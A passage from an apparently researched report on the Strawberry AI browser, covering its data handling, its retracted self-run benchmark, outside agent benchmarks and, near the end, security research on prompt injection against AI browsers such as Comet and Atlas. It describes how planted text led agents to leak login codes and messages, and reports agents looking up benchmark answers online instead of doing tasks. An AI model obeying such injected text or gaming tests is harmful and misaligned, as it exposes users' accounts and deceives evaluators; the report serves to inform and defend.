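The audit firm Prescient Assurance issued a SOC 2 Type 1 report, which assesses the design of Strawberry's security controls as of 13 May 2026. Strawberry says that such a report doesn't show that the controls work over time.

### Which AI companies receive the content

Strawberry's privacy policy allows it to send web page content, among other material, to the AI companies whose models its companions use. This can include information the user never deliberately submitted, because the agent also reads the local logs of its exchanges with websites. The company tries to filter out passwords and other sensitive data but warns that it may miss some. Under its acceptable use policy, customers should treat any login details a companion encounters as exposed until they have checked.

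The privacy policy refers customers to a separate list of subprocessors, the outside firms that handle data for Strawberry, and doesn't name the model providers itself. In older terms, Strawberry gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini as examples of its providers. Depending on the model in use, any of these, or another provider such as xAI, might receive the text of a page.

Free users get only "curated" models, according to Strawberry's *Pricing* page. Paying customers can choose the model, but the automatic switch to a backup could send their text to a different supplier. Strawberry gives customers 30 days' notice before it adds or replaces a subprocessor. If they object and the company can't offer an alternative, either side may end the affected part of the service.

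The promise not to train AI models on customers' content depends partly on these outside providers. Under the data processing agreement, Strawberry turns off training and the retention of submitted text "where the provider supports such settings". A provider without such a setting might therefore keep a customer's text for a while.

Employees can use their own ChatGPT subscriptions for chats and for the memory work that a companion does overnight. According to Strawberry's privacy policy, AI partners that a user enables operate under their own privacy policies. The settings in an employee's ChatGPT account may therefore determine what happens to the firm's customer list, so the employer should check them before anyone connects a plan.

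### How much to allow

Strawberry's *Security and control best practices* recommends limiting each new workflow to reading and drafting until the user trusts the output, then adding write actions. It advises against "Always allow" for tools that send messages, change records, delete data, invite users or spend money. Before approving an important action, users should check which account and app it involves, whether the companion has current data and whether they can undo the result.

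This is good advice, but it takes away much of the time saving the company advertises. If the payroll firm's companion adds 70 contacts to Attio and asks about each one, the salesperson faces 70 cards. At ten seconds each, that takes about twelve minutes, and few people will read the sixtieth as carefully as the third. Seventy careless clicks provide hardly any more review than a saved permission, and they make the lack of checking less obvious because they leave a record of approval.

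The best guide to what to allow without asking seems to be how much harm a mistake would do. Somebody can delete an extra CRM contact, so the salesperson could check the first ten and then allow only that action for the rest of the chat. Emails to 70 prospects can't be taken back, so each should have its own approval card, even if that means sending fewer. A permanent permission needs more caution than a temporary one, because colleagues can edit a shared companion's instructions after the user has saved the permission. For routines, the company suggests scheduling only the preparation and leaving sends, purchases and deletions to a person.

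Strawberry's *It can be safe when access and approval match the job* argues that an agent's actions are usually more dangerous than its reading, since a user can correct an inaccurate summary. This holds for mistakes, but a correction can't restore confidentiality once a companion has sent a salary negotiation to an AI provider, and the user may never have seen an approval prompt. The page also advises giving an agent access only to the tabs and accounts the task needs. For the trade-fair job, those are Attio, LinkedIn and the sales mailbox, with the firm's payroll system left unconnected and its tabs closed.

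## The company's own performance tests and the one it retracted

How much a team can let a companion do without asking also depends on how often it gets the work right. Strawberry retracted the performance scores it had advertised for several months in 2026 after finding eight defects in its test. In that test, which it ran in February, its browser scored 99.2 out of 100, against 90.8 for Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity, and 73.3 for OpenAI's Atlas. Strawberry has designed a better test but seems not to have published any results from it.

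### The test of February 2026

Strawberry described the test as twelve tasks in three tiers, modelled on work its users do every day. The first tier covered research, such as finding which programming languages a software company uses. The second covered work across several systems with separate logins, such as finding sales leads on LinkedIn, checking them against a CRM and adding the new ones to an email campaign. The third required judgments about messy or changing content, such as which fitness influencers would suit an advertising campaign.

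Each task was worth 100 points: 35 for accurate data, 25 for good sources, 25 for completeness, 10 for insight and 5 for speed. A browser's overall score was its average across the tasks. Google's NotebookLM, an AI tool for working with documents, did the grading. Strawberry argued that this removed the subjectivity of a team grading its own product, but admitted that exact scores would vary if someone repeated the test.

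By the company's account, Strawberry asked a few setup questions and then finished all twelve tasks on its own in 43 minutes. Comet's data was nearly as accurate, but it kept stopping to ask about formatting and filters. Atlas often ignored instructions, such as by collecting C++ projects when the task called for TypeScript. The company said users could leave Strawberry to run but had to watch Comet.

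The scoring system doesn't support that reading, because it gave no points for working independently. Comet could have lost speed points because of interruptions, but those explain at most 5 points of the 8.4-point gap between the two browsers. The rest must have come from lower scores for the quality of Comet's output, which Strawberry itself called solid.

The results article also made the tasks sound much bigger than they probably were. Strawberry's *Benchmarks Specification*, which the company published so that others could repeat the test, sets far smaller tasks.

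| Task | Results article | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Check which technology software companies use | 100 companies | 2 |
| Try free versions of business software | 50 products | 2 |
| Analyse a venture capital firm's investments | 12 investments | 2 |
| Find sales leads who aren't in the CRM | 150 or more | 2 |
| Study popular software projects on GitHub | 50 projects | 5 |
| Vet influencers | 100 people | 5 |
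| Compare products across online shops | 100 products | 3 |

The company most likely ran the small version. Twelve tasks in 43 minutes is less than four minutes each on average, which seems far too short for vetting 100 influencers. The TypeScript mistake it reported for Atlas also matches the wording of the specification. If the company did run the small version, the test included nothing on the scale of the 200 companies in the launch report. A browser that researches two companies well may still lose track in a list of 100. The company doesn't mention this mismatch among the eight defects.

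### How the eight defects could change a score

A copy of the results article from June 2026 still presented the scores without a warning. Some time between then and September, the company had an AI coding agent examine the test, and staff reviewed its findings. Strawberry's *Auditing our own published benchmark for reproducibility* concludes that an outsider could not recreate the same starting conditions, give the browsers the same instructions and mark the results the same way without asking the company for information.

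The most embarrassing defect was in how the test measured supervision. The specification required each browser to report whether it had finished without the user's help and to rate its own autonomy from 1 to 10, so a browser that stopped five times could still give itself a 10. The ratings weren't part of the 100 points and probably didn't affect the 99.2, but they left the company with little more than its own impression to support its claim about Comet. Two tasks also required the browser to show the user a list for approval, so a browser that followed the instructions could not have completed the suite alone.

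Three of the twelve tasks needed accounts that outsiders couldn't get: a paid LinkedIn sales or recruiting account and accounts on Strawberry's own CRM and applicant tracking system. The company told testers without these accounts to skip those tasks and average the other nine. A hypothetical browser that scored 95 on each of the nine tasks and 60 on each of the other three would average about 86, but its average would rise to 95 if testers skipped the three.

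NotebookLM graded the browser's output using the scoring rules but no answer key, so a neat, confident table full of wrong figures could score well. Scores also depend on which model does the grading. When Browser Use, the maker of a competing browser agent, had eleven AI models grade the same 104 finished runs, the strictest passed 62.5% and the most lenient 83.7%. Strawberry used the same grader for all three browsers, which should make the ranking more reliable than the scores, though a grader can still favour one browser's writing style.

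The rules also left the grader a lot of discretion. The grader could deduct 5 to 10 points for each factual error. A browser that made two such errors in every task and lost no other points would average 90 with a lenient grader and 80 with a strict one. That difference is larger than Strawberry's lead over Comet, yet the company quoted scores to one decimal place. The specification also lists the 20-point penalty for invented data twice, once under accuracy and once among general penalties that apply separately, so one grader might deduct 20 points for an invented fact and another 40.

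Strawberry's browser averaged 99.2, losing only about 10 of the test's 1,200 points, roughly the deduction for one or two factual errors. Either the browser was nearly flawless or the grader missed mistakes. Nobody can check, because the correct answers came from the live web and the company saved no copies. Some tasks were to find that day's most popular GitHub projects or Product Hunt launches, so browsers tested on different days would have had different tasks.

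Strawberry also didn't keep a proper record of the runs, including which version of each browser it tested. It released at least three beta versions between 17 and 24 February, one of which changed the default AI model. The 99.2 result could have come from any of these or from an earlier version. The specification called for only one run per browser, so the results could depend a good deal on luck. In Browser Use's tests, an agent scored 85% in a single run but completed 104 of 106 tasks at least once when given five attempts.

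The company also concluded that none of the test's tasks were hard for its own product. Tasks a browser already does well raise its score and hide its weaknesses, and they may exaggerate its lead if rivals are better at other things.

Faulty benchmarks aren't unusual. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a test of AI coding ability, its automated review flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken. Strawberry deserves some credit for publishing its mistakes in detail and keeping the old article online, marked as superseded. But by its own account, the self-grading problem had been visible to readers for months and none had caught it.

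### The GAIA score

The eighth defect was a separate claim in the same article that Strawberry had scored about 78% on GAIA, a public test of AI assistants with 466 questions that each take several steps to answer. Strawberry called its result the highest of any downloadable AI browser. It compared this with 67.36% for an unnamed OpenAI product and over 65% for the AI agent Manus. It said the top score on the leaderboard was around 91% and attributed it to research labs with custom systems.

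Strawberry has retracted the claim. It had neither linked to a submission nor said which part of GAIA it used. The part matters because GAIA's developers published the answers to some questions and withheld the rest. A score on the questions with published answers is easier to inflate, even by accident, since those answers may have been in a model's training data. Strawberry marks the figure "Not repeated" in the audit and calls the numbers from the February suite "not citable" on its page of canonical facts. It hasn't said that 78% was wrong, and the figure may be roughly right, but outsiders can't check it.

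Strawberry took four passes to remove the retracted scores from its website. On the fourth, the team discovered that an internal instruction file for writing new web pages still listed the scores as fit to cite, so the next batch of pages would have repeated them. Copies elsewhere are harder to correct. Anyone who finds the version posted on Strawberry's documentation site in May will see 99.2 in the opening summary, with no warning that the score was retracted.

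### The Agentic Work Index

The replacement is the Agentic Work Index. In *What browser agents can, and cannot, reliably do at work*, Strawberry presents its method before any results, arguing that a method published afterwards could have been shaped to fit them. The index has twenty tasks, ranging from a four-minute lookup to a half-hour job, in eight categories: research across tabs, extracting data behind a login, filling in forms, updating a CRM, sorting an inbox, reconciling calendars, building lists and monitoring competitors.

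The Index measures completion, correctness, human effort and where the agent stopped. The work counts as finished only if the result exists, for example as rows in a sheet or a submitted form. It counts as correct only if it matches an answer key written before the run, and a confident wrong answer scores zero. The person running the test measures human effort by logging the time of every clarification, correction and manual step. Stopping at an approval request or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) counts as correct behavior.

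Strawberry's product is supposed to ask before important steps, which makes its autonomy hard to score. If the payroll firm's companion pauses once for approval before it changes a customer record, the pause could count as a failure of autonomy or as good behaviour. Strawberry plans to publish two autonomy scores, one that discounts approval prompts and one that counts them in full. It admits that the first favours its own product.

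Most tasks use invented files and records that anyone can regenerate exactly. Some contain deliberate traps. In one set of duplicate contacts, for example, the most complete record isn't the oldest, so an agent that follows the wrong rule will keep the wrong one. Two invoices exist only as images. When a task needs the live web, the team is supposed to save a copy. At the time of the audit, it had saved three of six pricing pages. Two other sites blocked the attempt, and one vendor had no pricing page. Three answer keys were still empty because their answers depend on the day of the test.

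Two people score each result independently, and at least one must have no connection to any vendor. If their scores differ by more than three points, a third person decides. The scorers use fixed checks, most of them pass-or-fail and a few with a published scale for partial credit. The software calculates the score from what they observe, so nobody can enter one by hand. A browser gets a second attempt only if one of nine listed reasons made the first invalid. A crash caused by the browser counts as a result.

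Strawberry also named in advance four tasks on which it expects its product to do badly: a quick lookup of three prices, a search of a restricted directory, an irreversible merge of CRM records, and a long unattended crawl through web pages. Their results are included in every average. The CRM merge is presumably on the list because a companion that asks before an irreversible step loses points on the stricter autonomy score.

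These rules fix most of the problems that made the old scores impossible to check, but Strawberry still influences the test. It chooses the tasks and operates every rival product itself. Although all the browsers get the same instructions, Strawberry's staff probably know best what wording suits their own, and they also choose each rival's settings. Rivals receive notice before publication and may reply, but they don't set up their own products. An independent scorer can catch unfair marking but not an unfair choice of tasks. The four declared losses are a good sign, though they don't show how much the other sixteen tasks favour Strawberry.

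Twenty tasks is also a small sample. A browser that finished 16 of them would have a success rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval for similar tasks would be about 58% to 92%. Two browsers that finished 16 and 14 tasks could easily swap places the following month. Strawberry acknowledges that any single run has a wide margin of error and predicts that people will quote single months without mentioning it.

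Making the test repeatable also limits it to accounts that are free and open to anyone, which rules out LinkedIn's paid sales and recruiting products. Sales teams and recruiters spend much of their time in tools like these, so a buyer in either field would still need to try the browser on their own accounts.

### Version 1.0 without a current score

Strawberry scheduled the first scored run for September 2026, with new results every month. By early December it appears to have published none. Stanciuc gave no performance score in the launch report, and Strawberry didn't mention test results in its release summaries for 26 October or 16 November. The company released version 1.0 without a current comparative score. Outsiders can't tell why. It may have struggled to find an independent scorer, or it may have run the test and disliked the outcome.

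Meanwhile, the company has made marketing claims that its measurements don't yet support. In October, Strawberry compared its features with those of 26 other products but gave no test scores. Its page of canonical facts cites the Index to support the claim that Strawberry is the best agentic browser, but the Index has no results. Under the Index's rules, the company also refuses to claim hours saved, because "A before-time nobody recorded is a guess," yet its tagline is "Do hours of work in minutes".

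### Two receipts from engineering work

Strawberry has published two "receipts" under the new rules, each a detailed account of a single job. Strawberry's *Real runs* lists both and describes them as internal engineering work, not customer results. Each receipt covers the agent's starting material, the steps it took, which steps a person approved, the output and what went wrong.

One receipt is the benchmark audit. The other, Strawberry's *Turning a tool registry into 96 verified integration pages*, describes how an AI agent wrote a web page for each app Strawberry connects to. The team first built a program that used twelve rules to check the pages against facts in the company's code, such as which operations an app supports. The agent then wrote the pages in batches of twelve. A person read one full page per batch, or about eight of the 96, plus the passages on each app's drawbacks.

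The program twice reported success on groups of pages it had never opened because their file names didn't fit the pattern it was looking for. It also let through 194 false statements that Strawberry ran only on Macs, because it checked them against the company's fact file for language models, which contained the same mistake. Staff corrected the program and ran it again, and the final check of 172 pages found no errors. The company can't say how many false claims the program caught before then, because the program never saved its reports.

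Likewise, when a companion checks its own research, a clean result means little if nobody knows what was actually checked. The receipts are very weak evidence about the browser, though, because both jobs ran in a coding agent on the company's own files, without a companion or any connected app. The company also didn't record how long the jobs took or measure their cost separately. Strawberry says it won't publish a customer's work without approval of the exact page and figures, which may explain why no customer appears. But it could publish a sales or recruiting job done by one of its own companions without a customer's approval.

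## User reports and independent tests of browser agents

Strawberry has not published results from its new index or a detailed account of a customer's job, so the evidence on how well its companions do real work comes mostly from scattered user reports. Researchers have tested other browser agents much more thoroughly, but those agents improved so fast during 2026 that scores from the spring are already a poor guide to their current performance.

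### What users report about Strawberry

Strawberry quotes six users on its pricing page. Litsa D., head of talent at Float, says that "90% of the profiles were spot on" and that the browser beat every external tool Litsa had used to find candidates. Damian Pawłowski of lablab.ai reports getting more than 270 leads and saving at least ten hours. Marta Mierzejewska, a senior technical recruiter at the automation company Zapier, used Strawberry to fill some very niche roles.

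Strawberry chose these statements for its pricing page, so they are unlikely to include any from users who gave up on the browser. The statements have no dates or version numbers. The recruiter's figure leaves out any suitable candidates the companion overlooked, and the count of 270 leads doesn't show how many were worth contacting. The ten hours may be only an estimate.

Still, 90% is believable, and how good it is depends on the job. A recruiter can remove 20 bad profiles from a list of 200 in a few minutes, but if a companion emails all 200 people before anyone checks the list, 20 of them will get a message by mistake.

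Complaints are easier to find on Product Hunt, where Strawberry had a rating of 4.8 from just 12 reviews in January 2026. After the October 2025 beta launch, one person installed the browser on Windows 10 and got an empty white window. Another had it copy LinkedIn statistics into a Google sheet, found it slow and wanted to follow the agent's steps. The team replied that it was putting quality before speed. In comments on the April 2025 pre-beta, users reported a failed sign-up and missed their Chrome extensions. The team admitted that the browser used a lot of memory and battery. Strawberry has since added extensions and the work trace, so at least two of these complaints are out of date.

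The most detailed outside trial is *Strawberry Browser vs Comet Which AI Browser Saves More Time?* (2025), a post on the blog of CrePal, another AI company. The blogger used Strawberry's beta version 0.9.7 alongside Perplexity's Comet from 3 to 7 November 2025. Strawberry took 3 minutes 42 seconds on average to find eight sources and turn them into an outline, against 4 minutes 28 seconds for Comet. It was also faster at copying prices from five software companies' pages into a table, while Comet was slightly faster at summarising a video. When the blogger asked for 20 podcast hosts who were open to pitches, two of the contacts Strawberry found were generic inboxes. Strawberry also opened more tabs than it needed and used more memory than Comet.

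The two bad contacts out of 20 match the recruiter's 90%, but the trial mainly measured speed, and the blogger doesn't describe checking the results against known answers. The comparison also favoured Strawberry, because the blogger ran its agent against Comet's small preset automations, called "Recipes", rather than Comet's own agent. That is probably much of the reason the blogger found Comet needed more nudging. The post's links to both products carry a tag that ChatGPT adds to links, so a chatbot supplied at least those links and may have helped with the text. Most importantly, Strawberry had neither lasting memory nor sub-agents at the time of the trial, almost a year before version 1.0.

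*AI Web Browsers*, a guide by Dilmegani that the research firm AIMultiple updated on 26 October 2026, describes running identical tasks on ten browsers. Its section on summarising a web page gives results for other browsers but, for Strawberry, only the remark that "early demonstrations suggest strong autonomous capabilities". The guide still calls Strawberry alpha software and too immature for production use. That assessment is almost certainly not about version 1.0, although that version came out the day the guide was updated. None of the other reports is clearly about version 1.0 either.

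### ClawBench

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can finish ordinary errands on real websites. Its 153 tasks, on 144 live sites, include booking appointments, placing orders and applying for jobs. One task is to order a single Pad Thai on Uber Eats for delivery to the user's home, with the note "no peanuts".

A successful run would normally end with a real order. To prevent this, a person first did each task, and the researchers identified the final request the browser sends to the website, such as the one that places the order. When an agent reaches the same point, their software records the request and blocks it. Everything before that, including logins, pop-ups and bot checks, happens on the real site. An AI judge then compares the agent's recording with the person's and passes or fails the run, with no partial credit, so an order for the wrong quantity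 would fail.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the test and was also one of the eight models in it. It came first with 33.3%, ahead of Qwen 3.5 with 26.1%. Favouritism doesn't seem to explain the lead, since human reviewers passed slightly more of Sonnet's runs than the judge did. Sixty-eight of the tasks were not solved by any model. Strawberry had made Sonnet 4.6 its default model in February, two months before the paper appeared.

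Many failures came late in the job. Agents often filled in the forms and then stopped before pressing "Submit" or "Place order". Others got stuck at bot checks and kept trying. Sonnet's failed runs had a median of 120 browser actions, compared with 64 for its successful ones. If a companion is still clicking long after the job should have finished, the user should probably step in.

By May 2026, the project's own page, which ecosyste.ms' *ClawBench* reproduces, listed 56.9% for the same Sonnet model on the same 153 tasks, up from 33.3%, and 61.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers had replaced the harness, the software that shows the model a web page and carries out its clicks. Sonnet completed 51 tasks with the original harness, OpenClaw, and 87 with the later one, Hermes. The page's introduction still gives 33.3% as the top score.

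The project has released a second set of 130 tasks on 63 platforms. Scoring now has two stages, according to TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench*. Software first checks whether the agent reached the right final request, and an AI judge then checks the contents, so a request with the wrong delivery address fails. In the May results, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the right request in 71 of the 130 tasks, but the judge accepted the contents of only 58. Under a stricter rule that fails ambiguous cases, only 32 passed. An approval card could catch some requests with wrong details, provided that Strawberry shows one and the user reads it.

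### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and newer scores

ClawBench originally varied the model and kept the harness fixed. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, varied models, harnesses and benchmarks. They made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, costing about $40,000. The benchmarks cover web navigation, customer service, coding and science, and each has its own scoring rules. They report cost next to accuracy, and they also used AI to search the records of some runs for things not reflected in the scores.

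Those records showed that some agents looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task. In a simulated airline test, agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. More reasoning lowered accuracy in most of the runs where the researchers compared effort settings, so a more expensive setting may not work better.

The leaderboard's web scores look low now. *Browser-Use*, its page for an agent built on Browser Use's software, lists a best score of 40% on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and 38.8% on AssistantBench, which tests multi-step research. The newest models on the page date from August 2025. A year later, *Computer-use leaderboards*, compiled by Yutori, another AI vendor, listed 97.7% on Online-Mind2Web for an agent called Hark. Human graders produced that score, and different grading may explain part of the rise but can hardly explain most of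 it.

Online-Mind2Web consists mostly of finding things, however, and agents do much worse on some other kinds of work.

| Test | Work | Highest score listed | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 tasks on live sites, mostly reading | 97.7% | August 2026 | Yutori |
| BU Bench | 100 tasks on live sites | 80% | June 2026 | Browser Use |
| MyPCBench | 184 personal-assistant tasks with logged-in accounts | 62.0% | July 2026 | Yutori |
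| ClawBench, first set | 153 tasks that end in a submission | 61.4% | May 2026 | ecosyste.ms |
| ClawBench, second set | 130 tasks that end in a submission | 44.6% | May 2026 | ecosyste.ms |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 long jobs on a computer | 20.6% | July 2026 | Yutori |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because the tests have different rules and time limits. Still, the broad pattern is plausible, with agents doing best at looking things up and worst at long jobs with many steps, where there are more chances to go wrong.

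All of these scores are also older than the strongest current models. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as a new frontier in computer and browser use. Two papers from November tested that autumn's agents. *EverydayBench* (2026) tested 23 agent setups on 77 tasks on the live web, using success criteria that people had written in advance. The best setup passed 42 tasks (54.55%). *ShellBench* (2026) gave agents 100 everyday tasks that weren't specific to browsers, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 62.5% of single attempts on average.

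In *EverydayBench*, the best setups most often lost points for claims that the cited page did not fully support. In the payroll firm's list, for example, a cell might say "head of finance" but link to a staff page that gives the person's title as "accounts manager". Because the link works and the name is real, the salesperson has to open the page and read it to find the error.

### Right once and right every time

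A score of 62.5% could mean that an agent always succeeds at the same five-eighths of its tasks, or that it has a 62.5% chance of succeeding at each one. The difference hardly matters for a one-off job, but it matters a lot for a weekly routine.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When models had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, and the best model scored 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies that model as GPT-6.2 Astra.

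Repetition alone explains much of that drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. These are single questions, without any browsing. An agent that has to make dozens of correct choices in one job has far more chances to make a mistake, although it can also notice and undo some of its mistakes.

Researchers measure an agent's consistency by comparing pass@k, the share of tasks it solves at least once in k tries, with pass^k, the share it solves in all k. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) reports both for one agent on 161 tasks. The agent solved 73.9% of them at least once in three runs but only 51.6% every time. With a method for turning mistakes into lasting lessons, the figures rose to 80.7% and 64.6%. The larger gain was in tasks solved every time, which gives some reason to hope that saving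 corrections in a companion's skill will make its routines more consistent, though nobody has published such a test with Strawberry.

In *ShellBench*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all three attempts on 48.8% of the tasks. With a 62.5% chance of success on every task, it would have done so on about 24%. So the agent handled many tasks reliably and repeatedly failed at others. This is encouraging for a team that wants to automate one particular process, because a few trials can help show whether the agent can do it reliably.

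To build the payroll firm's list of 200 companies, the companion has to be consistent within a single run. Suppose it has a 98% chance of getting each row right, and errors in different rows are independent. It would then get an average of 4 rows wrong (200 × 0.02), and the chance of a fully correct list would be 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. For an even chance of a fully correct list, it would need about a 99.65% chance of getting each row right.

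If the 98% applied separately to each row's number of employees, head of finance and hiring status, about 94% of rows would be entirely correct, and around 12 rows in the list would have at least one error.

A spot check can easily miss a small number of errors. If four of the 200 rows are wrong, a random sample of 20 will contain none of them about 65% of the time. If 20 rows are wrong, the sample will miss them all only about 11% of the time. A spot check is therefore a good way to detect a list with many errors, but a clean sample doesn't make the other 180 rows safe to use unread.

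The errors are probably not independent. Suppose each of the ten sub-agents has a 2% chance of misunderstanding "hiring" and getting its whole batch of 20 wrong, and otherwise makes no mistakes. The average is still four wrong rows per list, but 82% of lists would be perfect and the rest would have 20 or more errors. A team could run the job several times without trouble and then get one of the bad lists. If the salesperson checked a couple of rows from every sub-agent, they would catch a batch-wide error that a random sample might miss.

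### What carries over to Strawberry

Strawberry does not appear in any of these benchmark results, and its score cannot be predicted from its underlying model alone. Changing the harness raised Sonnet's score from 33.3% to 56.9%. In *ShellBench*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 65.3% in the best of five harnesses and 55.4% in the worst. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which ran three models in four harnesses on 100 tasks, also found that the harness affects how much of a model's ability an agent can use, and recommends interpreting scores as results for the model and harness together. Strawberry has its own harness, which could be better or worse than any of those tested.

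Some differences between ClawBench and normal use of Strawberry should work in the browser's favour. ClawBench agents start with a fresh browser profile and often have to register an account, while a companion works in the user's signed-in session. ClawBench counts stopping before the final button as a failure, but a companion may stop there to get the user's approval. Built-in integrations also reduce the clicking a companion has to do.

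Other differences make Strawberry's work harder. Researching 200 companies takes longer than ordering one meal, and the low score on OSWorld 2.0 suggests that agents do worse on longer tasks. A meal order also has a clear right answer, whereas a companion may judge prospects differently than a salesperson would. MyPCBench, which uses logged-in accounts, is perhaps the closest match in the table, but it covers personal-assistant tasks, not sales or recruiting.

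The general results therefore suggest that Strawberry should be better at looking things up than at submitting forms, and at short jobs than at long ones. One good run doesn't show that a routine is dependable. The results also don't establish a success rate for Strawberry, so it would be wrong to tell a buyer that it fails two-thirds of the time because the top ClawBench score was once 33.3%, or to promise 97.7%.

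A team can get a more useful error rate from its own records. The payroll firm could have a companion research 100 companies it already knows on three different days, then check each list against its records. If errors are independent, 100 rows without a mistake would make an error rate above 3% unlikely, while 20 rows without a mistake could still occur with an error rate of almost 14%. The three lists would also show whether the companion gets the same companies wrong each time. A better skill might fix repeated errors, but if the errors varied, the firm would have to check every list.

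## Security experiments on AI browsers

A browser agent that works well on honest pages can still do harm if someone deliberately misleads it. It reads text that strangers wrote, such as web pages, emails and candidates' profiles, and it can use the accounts its user has logged in to. An attacker who gets it to obey planted text (prompt injection) can use those accounts without the user's password. Anthropic, which supplies models to Strawberry, regards every page an agent visits as a possible source of attack, and wrote in November 2025 that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem".

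### The rule that keeps websites apart

Since 1995, browsers have kept websites apart with the same-origin policy, which lets people keep a dubious website open next to their online bank. An origin consists of a web address's scheme (http or https), host name, and port (a number that identifies a service on the server). When a script on one page tries to read data from another page, the browser refuses unless all three parts match. Gmail and Attio have different host names, so a script on one can't read the other. The rule also covers a page embedded in another, as many advertisements are.

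The browser's same-origin policy restricts how scripts read data across sites, but it doesn't stop people from copying data between them. A salesperson can read a phone number in an email and paste it into the CRM. An agent can do the same, possibly without the salesperson knowing. Whatever the agent reads on one site stays in its working history, and it can type that material into the next site. The policy doesn't stop this because no script has read data across sites.

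Researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated an attack on Perplexity's Comet in the summer of 2025. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe hiding instructions in a Reddit comment. The user only had to ask Comet to summarise the page. Its assistant found the user's email address, read a one-time login code in the user's open Gmail account and posted both on Reddit. An attacker could use them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

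Brave reported the flaw on 25 July, and Perplexity made an incomplete fix within two days. The flaw seemed to be fixed by 13 August, but after publishing the details a week later, Brave found that Comet was still open to attacks of this kind. Perplexity had also paid the security firm Trail of Bits to test Comet before its launch. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four prompt-injection techniques that could extract private information from Gmail.

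After testing AI browsers other than Comet, Brave called the problem "systemic" in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. Brave's *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* describes another affected browser. Brave's researchers write in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of their recommendations for its Atlas browser, but a university team still completed an attack on Atlas a few months later.

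### The University of Washington study

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven AI browsers in late January and early February 2026 for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They built harmless test pages on two separate domains, with invented facts such as which animals a person called Alice likes, and questioned each agent by hand. If an agent mentioned an animal from an embedded page, it had evidently read that page. They tested Atlas with and without Agent Mode, which lets it operate websites.

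| Browser | Reads embedded pages from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
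| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

Stealing data this way requires an agent that can read another site's content and send it somewhere. Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet could do both. The researchers completed the theft only on Atlas, where a page took data from a site embedded in it, and an embedded page, such as a malicious advertisement, took data from the page around it. The other three agents refused the simple planted instructions. The researchers didn't try more sophisticated instructions, which might succeed on those browsers.

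The safer browsers could do less. Firefox passed a page's text to the model only when the user pressed a summarise button, and it couldn't fill in forms. Copilot read every open tab but couldn't type into a page. Those limits would rule out most of the jobs Strawberry is sold to do.

The team also found a risk that doesn't require the agent to follow malicious instructions. Near the end of the tests, Comet answered a question about Alice's favourite animals by combining seven animals from earlier chats and pages. A fake bank website could exploit this mixing. The agent might recognise the site as fraudulent during the visit but save its phone number, then offer that number weeks later when the user asks how to reach the bank.

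The researchers gave every company more than 60 days' notice. Google, Microsoft and Brave sent thoughtful replies, but OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt-injection attack. "Browser agents aren't ready for the public," Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington, and the paper recommends that users avoid them for now. Microsoft partly funded the research, and its browser was among the more restrictive. The team has published its test pages so others can repeat the comparison.

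### Four classes of data flow

The Washington team asked which boundaries an agent could cross. In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* described more generally how such crossings combine into attacks. The firm had broken into several AI browsers but didn't name them, because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure.

Trail of Bits divides an agent's surroundings into four zones: the chat, the outside company's servers running the AI model, the websites where the user has private data, and the rest of the internet. It names four kinds of risky movement between them. "Injection" brings a stranger's text into the chat. "Context in" brings in private data from the user's accounts. "Context out" sends material from the chat to the outside world, and "reverse context in" uses the chat to change something in the user's accounts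 or browser.

The testers used injection alone to make an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. When they combined it with "context out", they could extract what the user had said in the chat. When they added "context in", they got data from other websites where the user was logged in. They also combined injection with "reverse context in" to log the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where the user might enter confidential information.

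In one experiment directly relevant to sales and recruiting, testers sent a malicious direct message on Instagram. When the recipient asked the agent to summarise the latest message or the Instagram page, the agent leaked contact names or parts of other messages. All the stolen data came from Instagram itself, so a rule against reading other sites would not have protected it. Trail of Bits lists LinkedIn among the sites with the same exposure because it also displays text from other users.

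The firm adds that many AI browsers are weeks or months behind on security fixes for Chromium, the open-source software underneath Chrome. An attacker could combine an old browser flaw with a prompt injection to take over the browser. Strawberry's *Report a vulnerability* lists faults in Electron, a toolkit that includes Chromium, among the problems the company asks people to report. Buyers may want to ask how quickly Strawberry passes on Chromium's fixes.

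### How often the attacks work

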